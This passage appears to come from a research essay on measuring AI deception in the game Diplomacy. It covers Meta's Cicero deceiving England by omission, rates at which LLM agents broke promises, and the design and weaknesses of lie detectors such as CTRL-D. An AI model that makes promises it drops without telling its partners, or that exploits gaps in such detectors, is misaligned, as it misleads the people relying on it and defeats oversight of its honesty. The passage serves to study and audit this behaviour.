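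On the public evidence, the least likely of the three explanations is that Cicero held to a scheme from the first message to the last, since the software had so little capacity for one. Either of the other two could easily explain the reassurance. The boast to Germany looks more like imitation, because nothing in a set of planned moves would prompt it.

### Is changing its mind a defence?

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, gave the second explanation in 2022, before the audit appeared. He wrote that Cicero's messages correspond to the actions it plans at the time, but that it sometimes "changes its mind". Park and colleagues answer that this cannot explain the North Sea episode, because Cicero allied with England only after planning with Germany to betray England. When AFP reported on the audit in 2024, Meta did not contest the finding. In SpaceDaily's version of the AFP story, Meta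 said that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that the company had no plans to use it in products.

Park and colleagues are right that one change of mind cannot explain the messages. A player who sincerely promised to protect England and then got a better offer from Germany would have spoken to England first, but Cicero spoke to Germany first. Two changes of mind, from attack to defence and back, would explain the messages. That would be a weak excuse from a human player, since people don't usually form and abandon a war plan twice in five minutes, but it is a fair description of how Cicero's software worked.

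Even so, Lewis's explanation is a weak defence against a charge of deception, though a better one against a charge of lying. By the third message, the plan was presumably to attack again. England still believed the promise, Cicero's own message to Germany mentioned that belief, and nothing in the published account suggests that Cicero corrected it. If Cicero meant the promise when it made it, it didn't lie to England. But it left England with a false belief that was useful to Cicero, which is deception by omission on Chisholm and Feehan's account.

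Discussion in 2025 and 2026 has turned to whether deception requires a stable intention. The intuitive argument for requiring one is that a deceiver keeps the same hidden aim throughout and says false things to serve it, whereas someone who changes their mind gives up one aim for another, usually because they have learned something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives this argument some support by warning that a model's beliefs are less stable than a person's. If plans as short-lived as Cicero's do not count as intentions, Cicero could not have intended to deceive England.

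If Cicero's plans were too brief to count as intentions, it couldn't sincerely intend to keep a promise either, and Meta's claim that its messages were honest when sent would mean very little. A player who receives a promise in Diplomacy wants to know what will happen when the orders are revealed. A plan that may change after the next message is a poor guide to that, and Cicero's human opponents had no way of knowing how quickly its plans could change.

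Other definitions from the same two years don't require stability. The definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* depends on whether an algorithm operates as though its claim were true, a question an auditor can ask about a single moment. Shkolnikov's depends on whether a system chose a message or a silence because of what the other person would then believe. Cicero's filter for messages that would hurt its position comes close to meeting Shkolnikov's condition, because it predicted how players would respond to each message and could do so however often the plan changed.

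Park and colleagues' standard seems too strict in one respect. They require an honest player to keep every commitment, so a player who tells an ally "I can't support you after all" before the orders are due would fail. Most people would call that player honest. An auditor can usefully check whether an agent whose plan changed told the player who was relying on the old one. This is fairly easy to see in a complete record, at least when the agent's messages to another player show the new plan.

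Cicero's design made such warnings unlikely when the new plan was an attack. The language model might have written "sorry, I'm going with Germany", but the filter would probably have rejected the message because it gave England a chance to defend. An agent built this way can make only promises that match its plan at the time and still regularly leave its allies relying on promises it has dropped.

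## Checking promises against moves automatically

To find out how often Cicero broke its promises, someone has to pick the promises out of thousands of messages and compare each one with the orders that followed. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), the researcher Jonathan May asked, "How much deception is the AI model doing?" May, Wongkamjan and their colleagues wrote a program that answers part of that question.

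The researchers ran 24 new games with paid players instead of using Meta's league games, so their figures come from an experiment, not a retrospective audit. But the program needs only messages and orders, so an auditor could run the same kind of check on games that are already public.

### Turning sentences into moves

To compare "I will support you there" with an order, a program must first identify which unit should do what, and where. Wongkamjan and colleagues used abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation that records who does what to whom in a sentence, regardless of the exact wording. They extended its vocabulary for Diplomacy, adding province abbreviations, demilitarised zones and a concept of betrayal that covers words such as "stab" and "traitor".

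Annotators then wrote AMRs for 8,878 utterances from games between people. They could see who was writing to whom, the season and the positions of the units, because players leave out whatever the map already shows. About half of the utterances (4,412) contained nothing about moves, such as "Lemme think about your idea". Another 3,306 left out a detail such as the unit's type or location, and 562 agreed to something without naming it. The remaining 598 (7%) included every detail.

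The researchers used these examples to train a parser, a language model that translates English into AMR. They scored it with Smatch, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the parser's output matches a human annotator's. The parser scored 22.8 before training on Diplomacy messages and 61.9 afterward. Giving it each message's sender and recipient raised the score to 64.6, and encoding those names separately raised it to 65.4. Replacing pronouns with country names and abbreviations with full province names then raised it to 66.6.

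So roughly a third of the structure still didn't match. Smatch covers every part of a sentence's meaning, including parts unrelated to moves, so it doesn't measure how often the parser gets a promised move wrong. The researchers had to test that separately.

### Sweden or Norway

For each move *a* that a player commits to in a message, the program checks whether *a* is in the set *A* of that player's final orders:

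BC(*a*, *A*) = 1 if *a* ∉ *A*, and 0 if *a* ∈ *A*.

BC stands for broken commitment. Accepting another player's proposal counts as a commitment to carry it out.

In the researchers' example, England has a fleet in Norway and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the sea next to both Norway and Sweden. England tells Germany that a German fleet in Sweden could go on to take St Petersburg from Russia, and offers to support the move into Sweden. Germany agrees, which commits it to the order "F SKA - SWE" (the fleet in the Skagerrak moves to Sweden).

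| What Germany's fleet does | Is "F SKA - SWE" in Germany's orders? | BC |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to Sweden | Yes | 0 |
| Attacks England in Norway | No | 1 |
| Moves to Denmark to defend against France, without telling England | No | 1 |
| Moves to Denmark after warning England that the plan is off | No | 1 |

The second row is a betrayal. The third is an unannounced change of plan, which leaves England supporting a move that never happens. The 1 in the last row is harder to justify, since the player openly withdrew the promise and England knew before orders were due, but the formula has no exception for withdrawn promises.

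Taken literally, the formula also covers only promises to do something. If France promises to stay out of Burgundy, it breaks the promise by moving there. The program evidently handles at least some of these cases, because it flagged France's move to Burgundy after France had agreed to keep it clear. The formula also doesn't specify which turn a promise concerns. An auditor who adapts it should add a reversed test for promises to stay out and match each promise to its turn.

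### What the program found in 24 games

People filled 69 of the seats in the new games, with two to four people per game, and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The games usually ended after 14 movement turns of ten minutes each. The human players earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours and knew beforehand that they would face a machine. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

The players and Cicero exchanged 27,665 messages. The program flagged fewer than 1 in 100 of them.

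| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

(The four groups add up to 41 more messages than the stated total, too few to matter here.)

By this measure, people broke promises to each other about twice as often as Cicero broke promises to them. Yet the players marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people.

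One possible reason is that players could tell Cicero was a machine and distrusted it. Throughout the game, they guessed which opponents were bots, and their F-score (a combination of precision and recall) rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, but only 17% agreed that the AI players had. A player who gets a reply that doesn't fit the conversation may well mark it as a lie when it is only a mistake.

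Alternatively, the players may have noticed real deception that the program can't detect. The experts' labels give this little support. Of the 1,868 messages that people received, the players suspected 289, and the experts agreed about five. The experts found seven other lies that the players had believed. The players therefore had a precision of under 2% and a recall of 42%, much worse than the program. However, the experts could also have missed lies that leave no trace in the game. Suspicion is worth recording as evidence of what a player believed, but it is a poor label for deception.

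The rates in the table also depend on how much each side talked. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107. An agent can lower its rate per message by chatting more, without keeping any more of its promises. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe Cicero's talk as more transactional than people's, which suggests that it made more promises per message. If so, a rate per promise would look even better for Cicero. An auditor who has already extracted the promises should report that rate too.

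### Correcting for the program's mistakes

Experts read 4,792 of the messages and marked the ones they considered lies. The table compares their marks with the program's flags.

| | Program flagged it | Program did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts saw a lie | 20 | 8 |
| Experts saw no lie | 19 | 4,745 |

Of the 39 flags, 20 were correct (a precision of 0.51), and 20 of the 28 lies were flagged (a recall of 0.71). With so many false alarms, the difference between Cicero and people may not be real.

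The simplest correction assumes that the program has the same precision and recall for every sender. About 27 of the 53 flags on Cicero's messages to people would then be right. If those 27 are 71% of the lies, the total is about 38, or 0.55% of the 6,960 messages. For messages between people, the same calculation gives about 25 lies from 35 flags, or 1.10%. Both rates shrink by the same factor, so the human rate is still twice Cicero's.

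Equal precision is an odd assumption, however, because precision depends on the base rate. If people do break more promises, a larger share of the flags on their messages should be right. A more sensible assumption is that an honest message is equally likely to be flagged whoever wrote it. In the experts' sample, that chance was 19 in 4,764, or 0.40%.

Let *q* be the share of messages flagged, *r* the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the true rate. Flags come from lies that the program catches and from honest messages that it misreads, so

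*q* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

For Cicero's messages to people, *p* is (0.76 − 0.40) / (71.4 − 0.40), or 0.51%. For messages between people it is (1.54 − 0.40) / (71.4 − 0.40), or 1.60%.

| | Flagged | Equal precision | Equal false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 0.55% | 0.51% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.22% | 0.88% | 1.16% |
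| Human to human | 1.54% | 1.10% | 1.60% |
| Human-to-human rate divided by Cicero-to-human rate | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

On this assumption, the program's errors make the relative difference between Cicero and the human players look smaller than it is. False alarms add about 0.4 percentage points to both rates, which is over half of Cicero's measured rate but a quarter of the human one.

The figure of three is still uncertain. The sample has only 19 false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.62%, which would put the ratio between 2.5 and 6.6. The false-alarm rate may also differ between senders. Cicero's talk about moves gives the parser plenty to misread, while people probably write more tersely and indirectly, which is harder to parse. If Cicero's false-alarm rate is 0.40%, the difference would disappear only if the rate for honest messages between people were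 about 1.2%, three times as high.

This can be roughly checked without the program. In a separate comparison covering four of the games, the experts labelled 1,611 messages that people had sent and considered 16 of them lies. The sample of 4,792 messages, which contains 28 lies, is also about four games' worth. If the two sets come from the same games, Cicero sent the remaining 3,181 messages and 12 lies. The lie rates would then be 1.0% for people and 0.4% for Cicero, a ratio of 2.6. With so few lies, one player who lied often could shift the ratio a good deal, but it falls between the two corrections.

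Cicero therefore probably kept its word about specific moves more often than the people it played. This fits Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest" and is unsurprising, because Cicero's design tied its messages to the moves it was planning for the current turn. The program tests Cicero on the kind of statement that Meta worked hardest to control.

### What the program misses

Players often lie about relationships, and the program can't check those lies. In one of the new games, Turkey (played by Cicero) proposed an alliance to Italy (played by a person). Italy answered "Of course!" and later deceived Turkey. Neither message names a move, so the program has nothing to compare with the orders.

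The program also looks back only one message, so it can miss a plan that two players put together over five or six. When a player accepts with just "Sure", the parser sometimes outputs a move that nobody mentioned, and the program then flags the player for not making it.

Conditional promises also cause false alarms. Turkey offered Italy a deal if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy replied, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged". The parser interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia. Italy made no such move, so the program flagged an honest message.

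Comparing promises with moves cannot detect deception by silence. A later paper from the same team, *Should I Trust You?*, uses keywords to sort lies in Diplomacy into deceptive moves, feigned trust, withheld information and false excuses. Only the lies about moves can be checked against the orders. One false excuse reads, "I had put that in as my orders and then forgot to change them". The orders show that the player made the move, but not whether the player forgot to change it.

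The program would miss some of the best-known accusations against Cicero for the same reasons. Neither the excuse about a phone call nor a general agreement with Russia not to attack names a move. The low rates in the 24 games don't contradict the examples Park and colleagues collected, because the two methods mostly cover different kinds of statement. Nobody has shown whether the lies the program misses are more common in people's messages or in Cicero's.

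### Running the check on published games

Cicero's 40 league games contain both messages and orders, so an auditor can look for broken commitments in the conversations that Meta released. Some other measurements that Wongkamjan and colleagues made in their 24 games can't be repeated with the league data. The league players did not mark messages they distrusted, so an auditor can't count perceived lies. Nobody asked the players for their planned moves before they negotiated either, which Wongkamjan and colleagues needed to measure persuasion.

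The auditor would also have to measure the program's errors again, because the new games had different players, who knew about the bot and had ten minutes per turn instead of five. Measuring precision only requires reading the flagged messages. Measuring recall takes much more reading, because few unflagged messages are lies. In the experts' sample, just eight of the 4,753 unflagged messages were lies, so an auditor who read 1,000 of them would expect to find about two. For 40 games, it is probably easier to read every message, starting with the flagged ones. Automatic checking becomes more useful when there are hundreds of games.

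### Language models as judges

Many such games now exist because general-purpose language models can play Diplomacy without special training. In 2025 the media company Every set a dozen models against one another, partly to see whether they would keep their promises. Its page has only anecdotes about individual models, which can't be used to calculate how often promises were broken.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, did calculate rates. Their software describes the board in text, collects each model's messages and orders, and passes the orders to a game engine. To track promises, they studied eight games for each of four models: Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3, Mistral-Small and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. The model under study always played France, mostly against small models, and each turn had three rounds of messages.

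The researchers used two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o as judges instead of a parser. The first looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. When it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. The second judge read France's orders for that turn and decided whether France had kept the promise.

The table shows the share of promises that the second judge considered broken. The last two rows combine the published figures, first using each model's own mix of promises and then giving every type equal weight.

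| Type of promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (staying out of a conflict) | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defence (not attacking, or protecting) | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Offence (joining an attack) | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support (supporting another unit) | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| All, with the model's own mix | 34.2% | 44.2% | 46.2% | 51.2% |
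| All, with equal weights | 38.7% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 53.2% |

Kimi-K2 broke promises most often overall, partly because nearly half of its promises were about joint attacks, which every model often failed to carry out. When each type of promise is weighted equally, its lead over Mistral-Small shrinks from five percentage points to under two. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke promises much less often than the others under either weighting. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

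Duffy and colleagues read the pattern across types as a sign that the models understand strategy, making promises that are easy to keep, such as neutrality, and breaking those that would limit their freedom most. Another explanation is that the models weren't very good at the game. The engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders in the main benchmark. When a model kept submitting invalid orders, the software gave its unit a hold order. This default hold fulfills a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise of support, even though the model didn't decide to do either.

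Rejected orders alone can't account for failure rates of 60% to 78%, but the instructions may account for more of the failures. They appear in the preprint that Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) released before the final paper. The standard prompts list the legal orders for a model's own units but leave out support for other players' units, which the model has to work out from the map. They also state that the model won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders, so it has to summarise its agreements. A model that leaves a promise out of its summary could break it by forgetting. The system prompt also discourages restraint by instructing every player to expand aggressively and avoid holding.

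The judges' instructions matter as well. The first judge counts "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, so a suggestion that the other player ignored can become a promise. It also counts conditional promises. The second judge has to answer whether the promise was kept, true or false, with no option for a condition that was never met. It then chooses a motive for each betrayal, such as "opportunistic" or "strategic", from a list that doesn't include a mistake in the orders. ("Chaotic" comes closest.)

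To check reliability, the researchers ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three randomness settings. The runs agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of 0.5. Cohen's κ is the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the runs achieved. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement, so they achieved 16 of the remaining 32 percentage points. This is only moderate agreement, and it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because all three runs could make the same error, such as mistaking a suggestion for a promise.

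A better test compares the judge's labels with people's. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) does this for tactics such as apologies and reassurance, but not for promises. Three experts labelled 128 messages, and the researchers compared several small language models with them. On average, the models agreed with the experts moderately well, and better than paid crowd workers had. They did best when the prompt included both instructions and examples. The models identified apologies and compliments easily, while their agreement with the experts on talk about moves, the category closest to promises, was in the middle of the range.

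The judges can also miss a betrayal because they check only one turn. In one case in the preprint, Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy in autumn 1906 to pull back two armies. In return it offered to move a French army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied, and France invaded in spring 1908. A judge that looked only at the orders for autumn 1906 could well have marked France's promise as kept.

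Duffy and colleagues divide by promises, while Wongkamjan and colleagues divide by messages, so the fiftyfold gap between these figures doesn't show how much more often language models break their word than Cicero does. If half of Cicero's messages to people contained a promise, 0.76% of messages would be 1.5% of promises. If one in ten did, it would be 7.6%. The models in the 2025 games probably did break more of their promises than Cicero, but nobody has run both counting methods on the same games. The results of the language-model games are public, so an auditor could recount them and separate promises the model ignored from support orders it attempted and got wrong.

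### Announcements in a fixed form

Researchers can avoid most parsing problems by making players announce their moves in a set format. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), language models play simple strategic games in which each publicly announces an action and then chooses one. The prompt for the choice repeats the model's own announcement, so forgetting can't explain a departure from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its announcement 56.6% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-v3.2 did so 54.0% of the time. But the prompt also includes how many others announced the same action, so some of these departures may be genuine changes of mind.

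*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares what agents in a sustainability game say they will do next turn with what they then do. The two differed in 44% of cases when the agents had no permission to lie and in 65% when they had it. Most of the increase came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34%. The paper calls every mismatch a lie, including threats that an agent did not carry out, even if it had relented. In the terms used for Diplomacy, these mismatches are broken commitments.

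A fixed format makes a broken promise easy to identify, but it doesn't show whether the player meant to keep it when making it. *When Agents Lie* (2026) adds a private planning stage to its repeated games to identify the promises that agents planned to break. The records of the 24 games with Cicero may allow a similar check, since Wongkamjan and colleagues logged the moves it was planning. If those logs include Cicero's plan at the time it sent each of the 53 flagged messages, comparing each message with the plan would show which promises contradicted it at the time and which Cicero dropped later.

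## Human games in which players marked their own lies

Comparing promises with moves shows that a player broke a promise, but not whether the player ever intended to keep it. Researchers can ask human players to mark their own lies, so that the record includes the speaker's own account of whether a statement was honest. Records of AI agents almost never include this. Researchers have used games with these labels to measure how well people and programs notice lies, and to build detectors that an auditor might try on an AI agent.

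### What the players marked

The main collection is the *Diplomacy* dataset from Peskov and colleagues, which has 17,289 private messages from 12 games between people. Senders marked each message as truthful or a lie, and receivers marked whether they believed it, though some receivers' marks are missing. Senders marked 842 messages (4.9%) as lies. *UNIDECOR* (2023), which combines deception datasets from many settings, notes that the other datasets in its collection do not label what the receiver believed.

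The dataset's web page includes one complete conversation. In spring 1901, Russia proposed an alliance to Turkey, Turkey suggested that both keep out of the Black Sea, and Russia agreed. Russia marked both of its messages as lies, and Turkey believed both. By autumn 1902, Turkey was asking Russia to take its fleet out of the Black Sea. Russia replied that it had missed the message about leaving. An outsider might well doubt that excuse, but Russia marked it as truthful. A promise check could have caught the false agreement about the Black Sea, but not the false offer of an alliance, because the offer names no move.

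In that conversation, the value "false" evidently means a lie. *PU-Lie* (2025), which tests seven detection models on the same messages, instead describes "true" as the value for a lie. An auditor who followed that description would treat about 95% of the messages as lies. The safest check is to count both values, since lies should be much less common.

The sender's mark distinguishes cases that a promise check treats alike. In the invented exchange about Sweden, Germany would mark its message as a lie only if it already planned to move there. If it changed its plan later or entered the wrong order, it would have correctly marked the message as truthful. Both methods would probably miss the true but misleading statement about the English fleet.

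Players may also forget to mark a lie, or disagree about what counts. One player marked "I'm not sure yet. Lots to think about." as a lie, though others might have considered it merely evasive. *PU-Lie* allows for this by treating the messages outside its set of known lies as a mixture of honest and deceptive messages. Having to mark every message may make players think harder about lying, so the rate of lying in ordinary games may differ from 4.9%.

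*Should I Trust You?* sorted the 842 lies by keyword, which gives a rough idea of what they were about. 286 contained a word such as "support", "move" or "hold", 79 fell under feigned trust, false excuses or withheld information, and 459 matched no keyword. These categories add up to 824, so 18 lies are unaccounted for. The keywords are crude, because a player can promise a move without using any of them, but probably more than half of the lies contained nothing that an auditor could compare with the orders.

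### How well people noticed

The receivers were poor at detecting lies. Only about a quarter of the messages they suspected were actually lies (precision 0.252), and they caught about a fifth of all lies (recall 0.203). They still did better than chance, since random suspicion would have been right only about 5% of the time.

These receivers did much better than the human players in the games with Cicero, but some of the difference may come from the labels, since senders can mark lies that the experts labeling the Cicero games could not see.

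Peskov and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the senders' marks from the conversation so far and which player was ahead in the game. Its precision was 0.263 and its recall 0.171, about the same as the human receivers'. Earlier dialogue may also be useful in other games, as *Looking Into The Past* (2026) concludes from a hidden-role game.

Low recall is unsurprising here. Players have good reason not to send a lie they think will be obvious, so the recorded lies are mostly ones the sender expected to work.

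### Language before a betrayal

A detector might do better by looking for changes over a whole relationship. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 249 online Diplomacy games with 145,000 messages. The players had not marked their lies, so the researchers defined betrayal by moves. Two players counted as friends if they repeatedly supported each other's units over at least three seasons. A betrayal was a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts, such as invading the friend's territory or supporting the friend's enemy. The researchers ignored cases where both players moved into the same empty province, because allies sometimes do this to keep it empty.

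A friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten or more seasons. A program could therefore appear to detect betrayal when it was only detecting newer friendships. To prevent this, Niculae and colleagues paired each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar stage of the game. They also used only messages sent before the last friendly act, while the victim was still cooperating.

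The eventual betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships. They also used fewer words about future plans than their victims and were slightly more polite, though the difference in politeness could be due to chance. Expressions of opinion and suspicion did not differ significantly.

These differences were too small to predict much. The researchers trained a classifier to tell seasons in friendships that later broke down from seasons in lasting ones, without splitting any game between the training and test data. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing "lasting".

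They then tried to identify the season just before the last friendly act, using only friendships that ended in betrayal. The classifier's F-score was 0.31. These seasons made up 14% of the total, so a program that flagged every season would have scored about 0.25. Some cues also changed direction as the attack approached. Betrayers, who had been slightly more polite than their victims over the whole friendship, became less polite near the end.

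Niculae and colleagues say that the classifier picked up signals that the players missed. That is true of the victims in the sample, but they all kept helping until their friend attacked. Someone who noticed the signs and attacked first would not appear as a victim, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well Diplomacy players in general see betrayal coming.

The labels also don't record when the betrayer decided to attack, so a cheerful message sent several seasons before the attack may have been sincere. An auditor should therefore treat a change in tone as a reason to read a conversation closely, not as evidence of a lie. The researchers don't expect high accuracy to be possible, because a reliable way to spot betrayal would let players avoid being betrayed.

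### Offers that are too good to be true

CTRL-D, the detector in *Should I Trust You?*, adds information about the board. It looks for offers that are attractive to the recipient but dangerous if the proposer doesn't keep to them. It extracts the proposed moves from a message using the same kind of parser that Wongkamjan and colleagues used to check promises. It then scores the moves with Cicero's value function, which estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves.

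Suppose player *j* makes an offer to player *i*. The offer contains a move that *j* wants *i* to make, written âᵢ, and a move that *j* promises to make, written âⱼ. Without the offer, *i* would have played aᵢ. Instead of keeping the promise, *j* might play aⱼ. If *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are the values of the position to each player, the three measures are:

Bait = *u*ᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

Switch = *u*ᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

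Edge = *u*ⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the proposer is honest. Switch is what the recipient loses by accepting if the proposer is dishonest. Edge is what a dishonest proposer gains from the recipient's acceptance.

For example, England has a fleet in London and France has one in Brest, with the English Channel between them. England suggests that France send its fleet to the Mid-Atlantic Ocean and promises to send its own to the North Sea. France had planned to hold in Brest. England could break its promise by entering the Channel, from which it could attack Brest next turn. The values below are invented.

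| French fleet | English fleet | Value to France | Value to England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic (as requested) | North Sea (as promised) | 0.18 | Not needed |
| Holds in Brest | North Sea (as promised) | 0.15 | Not needed |
| Mid-Atlantic (as requested) | English Channel | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Holds in Brest | English Channel | Not needed | 0.17 |

Bait is 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03, so the offer looks good to France. Switch is 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08, so France would lose more from a betrayal than it would gain from the deal. Edge, England's profit from luring the French fleet away, is 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04. An example in the paper has the same pattern. Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia, while Austria could also attack Italy in Trieste. Bait is about 0.054, Switch about 0.102 and Edge about 0.011.

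The three values measure how tempting and how damaging a betrayal would be. They do not depend on what England intends, so an honest England making the same offer on the same board would get the same values if the auditor assumed the same alternatives. To predict which messages were lies, the researchers trained a small neural network on messages with the senders' marks. Its input is the three values and a numerical summary of the message's wording from BERT, an older language model. The training data consisted of 344 messages with proposals that experts had annotated, including 59 lies, and 1,500 others that the parser processed automatically.

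### How well CTRL-D worked

The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 other messages from the same 12 games, 80 of them lies. They compared it with two methods that used a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In "direct judgment", they gave the model the board, the messages and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender, and asked it to answer "truthful" or "deceptive". In "alignment judgment", the model compared the predicted orders with the sender's statements, and the method flagged a message if at least as many orders conflicted with the statements as agreed with them.

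| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with proposals annotated by people | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| CTRL-D on messages that propose moves | 0.868 | 0.413 |
| Llama 3.1, direct judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1, alignment judgment | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Neural network from Peskov and colleagues | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Human receivers | 0.252 | 0.203 |

CTRL-D's precision is very high, but the figures imply that it flagged only 20 messages, of which 19 were lies. With so few messages, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. In the one false alarm, Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but did what it had proposed. A method that measures the temptation to betray can be expected to make this kind of error.

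The test sample also contains more lies than expected. *Should I Trust You?* says that the researchers drew the 1,000 messages without further selection. About 5% of the remaining messages were lies, so a random sample would contain about 50, but this one contained 80, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. Perhaps the researchers sampled whole conversations, some of which were full of lies. Either way, precision would be somewhat lower at the usual rate of lying. If CTRL-D caught the same share of lies and wrongly flagged the same share of truthful messages, its precision across the whole collection would be about 92%.

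More seriously, the training and test messages come from the same games. The wording of a message can reveal who wrote it, and a player who lied often in the training messages probably lied often in the test ones too. Niculae and colleagues avoided this problem by using different games for training and testing. The comparison also lacks a version of CTRL-D that uses only the wording, so it doesn't show how much Bait, Switch and Edge contribute.

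CTRL-D missed 61 lies. In 41 of them, the parser found no proposal, so there were no moves to evaluate. The parser made errors on the other 20, and correcting those by hand raised the number of lies caught from 19 to 24. Better parsing would help only a little, because most of the missed lies were not offers.

The preprint says the researchers aimed to maximise recall because they wanted to warn players about possible deception during a game, but its conclusion acknowledges that their detector has high precision and low recall. The published version no longer mentions maximising recall and describes the same recall of 0.238 as "good". An auditor can use such a detector to choose which messages to read first, but not to clear an agent, because it missed about three-quarters of the lies in this test.

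The language-model results are weak evidence about what current models could do. Llama 3.1 flagged almost half of the messages, and its precision of 0.095 was barely above the 0.080 expected from random flagging. It tended to mistake the orders Cicero predicted for the sender's real plan. When France truthfully said it was supporting another player's move, Llama flagged this as a contradiction because Cicero had predicted something else. According to the lead author's summary of *Should I Trust You?*, the researchers gave Llama instructions but no examples. A much stronger model given examples and the actual orders might do far better.

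### The check on webDiplomacy games

The team also ran the detectors on messages from Meta's restricted webDiplomacy collection, where nobody had marked any lies. Human reviewers read the flagged messages along with the earlier conversation and the final orders, and decided whether the sender had deceived the recipient. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages, and the reviewers agreed with 72.7% of the flags. Alignment judgment flagged 6.6%, and the reviewers agreed with 28.2% of those. Direct judgment flagged 41.3%, too many for people to check.

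The precision of 0.727 and the earlier 0.950 measure different things. The reviewers compared what the sender had committed to with what the sender then ordered, which identifies broken commitments, including changes of plan, whereas the marks in the 12 games identify lies. The reviewers may also have rejected flags on some messages that were lies about something other than moves.

Nobody reviewed the unflagged messages, so recall is unknown. Confirmed flags made up about 1% of all messages (0.727 × 1.4%). If people on webDiplomacy lied in about 5% of their messages, as they did in the 12 games, CTRL-D would have caught roughly one lie in five, which is close to its recall in the first test.

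According to the paper, the collection contains messages from Cicero as well as from people, although Meta describes it as a collection of human games. The paper reports no separate result for AI senders, so it does not show whether a detector trained on human lies works on an AI agent.

### Do AI agents lie in the same style?

CTRL-D partly relies on wording, and language models negotiate differently from people. Li and colleagues took 1,000 negotiations from human webDiplomacy games, had three language models write the next reply, and compared how often people and models used each of eight tactics per sentence. All three models differed substantially from people, especially in sharing personal thoughts and reassuring others. Training the models on 18,420 messages from successful human players narrowed the gap, mostly for rapport, compliments and apologies.

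These were small models writing single replies, so the exact differences may not apply to current agents. But if any agent is cheerful and polite to everyone, a detector that associates cheerfulness with betrayal will raise false alarms throughout the game. An agent trained to sound more like a person might cause fewer false alarms, but it would not necessarily lie the way people do.

People who are about to betray an ally may sound different because they know what they are planning. Meta's labels treated every message in Cicero's training data as sincere, so its language model learned to associate a liar's wording with the promised moves rather than with the attack that followed. Cicero may well reproduce the tone of human liars, but there is little reason to expect that tone more often when it is about to break a promise.

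Some researchers have started to compare deception by people and models directly, and *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) does so in social deduction games. For Diplomacy, an auditor's best option for now is to retest any detector on the agent being audited, which requires labels.

### Nobody marks the lies of an AI agent

An AI agent doesn't normally mark its own lies, so auditors have to use a substitute, such as whether the agent kept its promise or which role it had in the game. Either substitute can make a detector look better than it is.

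*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell wolves from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy in Werewolf games between language models. Much of what it learned may have been what each role has to talk about rather than signs of lying, because the same kind of classifier could tell ordinary villagers from players with special roles on the villagers' own side with 89.8% accuracy.

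An auditor could label Cicero's lies by comparing each message with the plan logged when Cicero sent it. The 24 games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues would suit this well, because the human players in those games marked their own lies. A researcher could train a detector on the 12 older games, then test it separately on the human players' messages and on Cicero's messages from the 24 games. If it failed on both, the new playing conditions might be the cause. If it worked on the human players' messages but not on Cicero's, human lies would be poor training data for detecting Cicero's lies.

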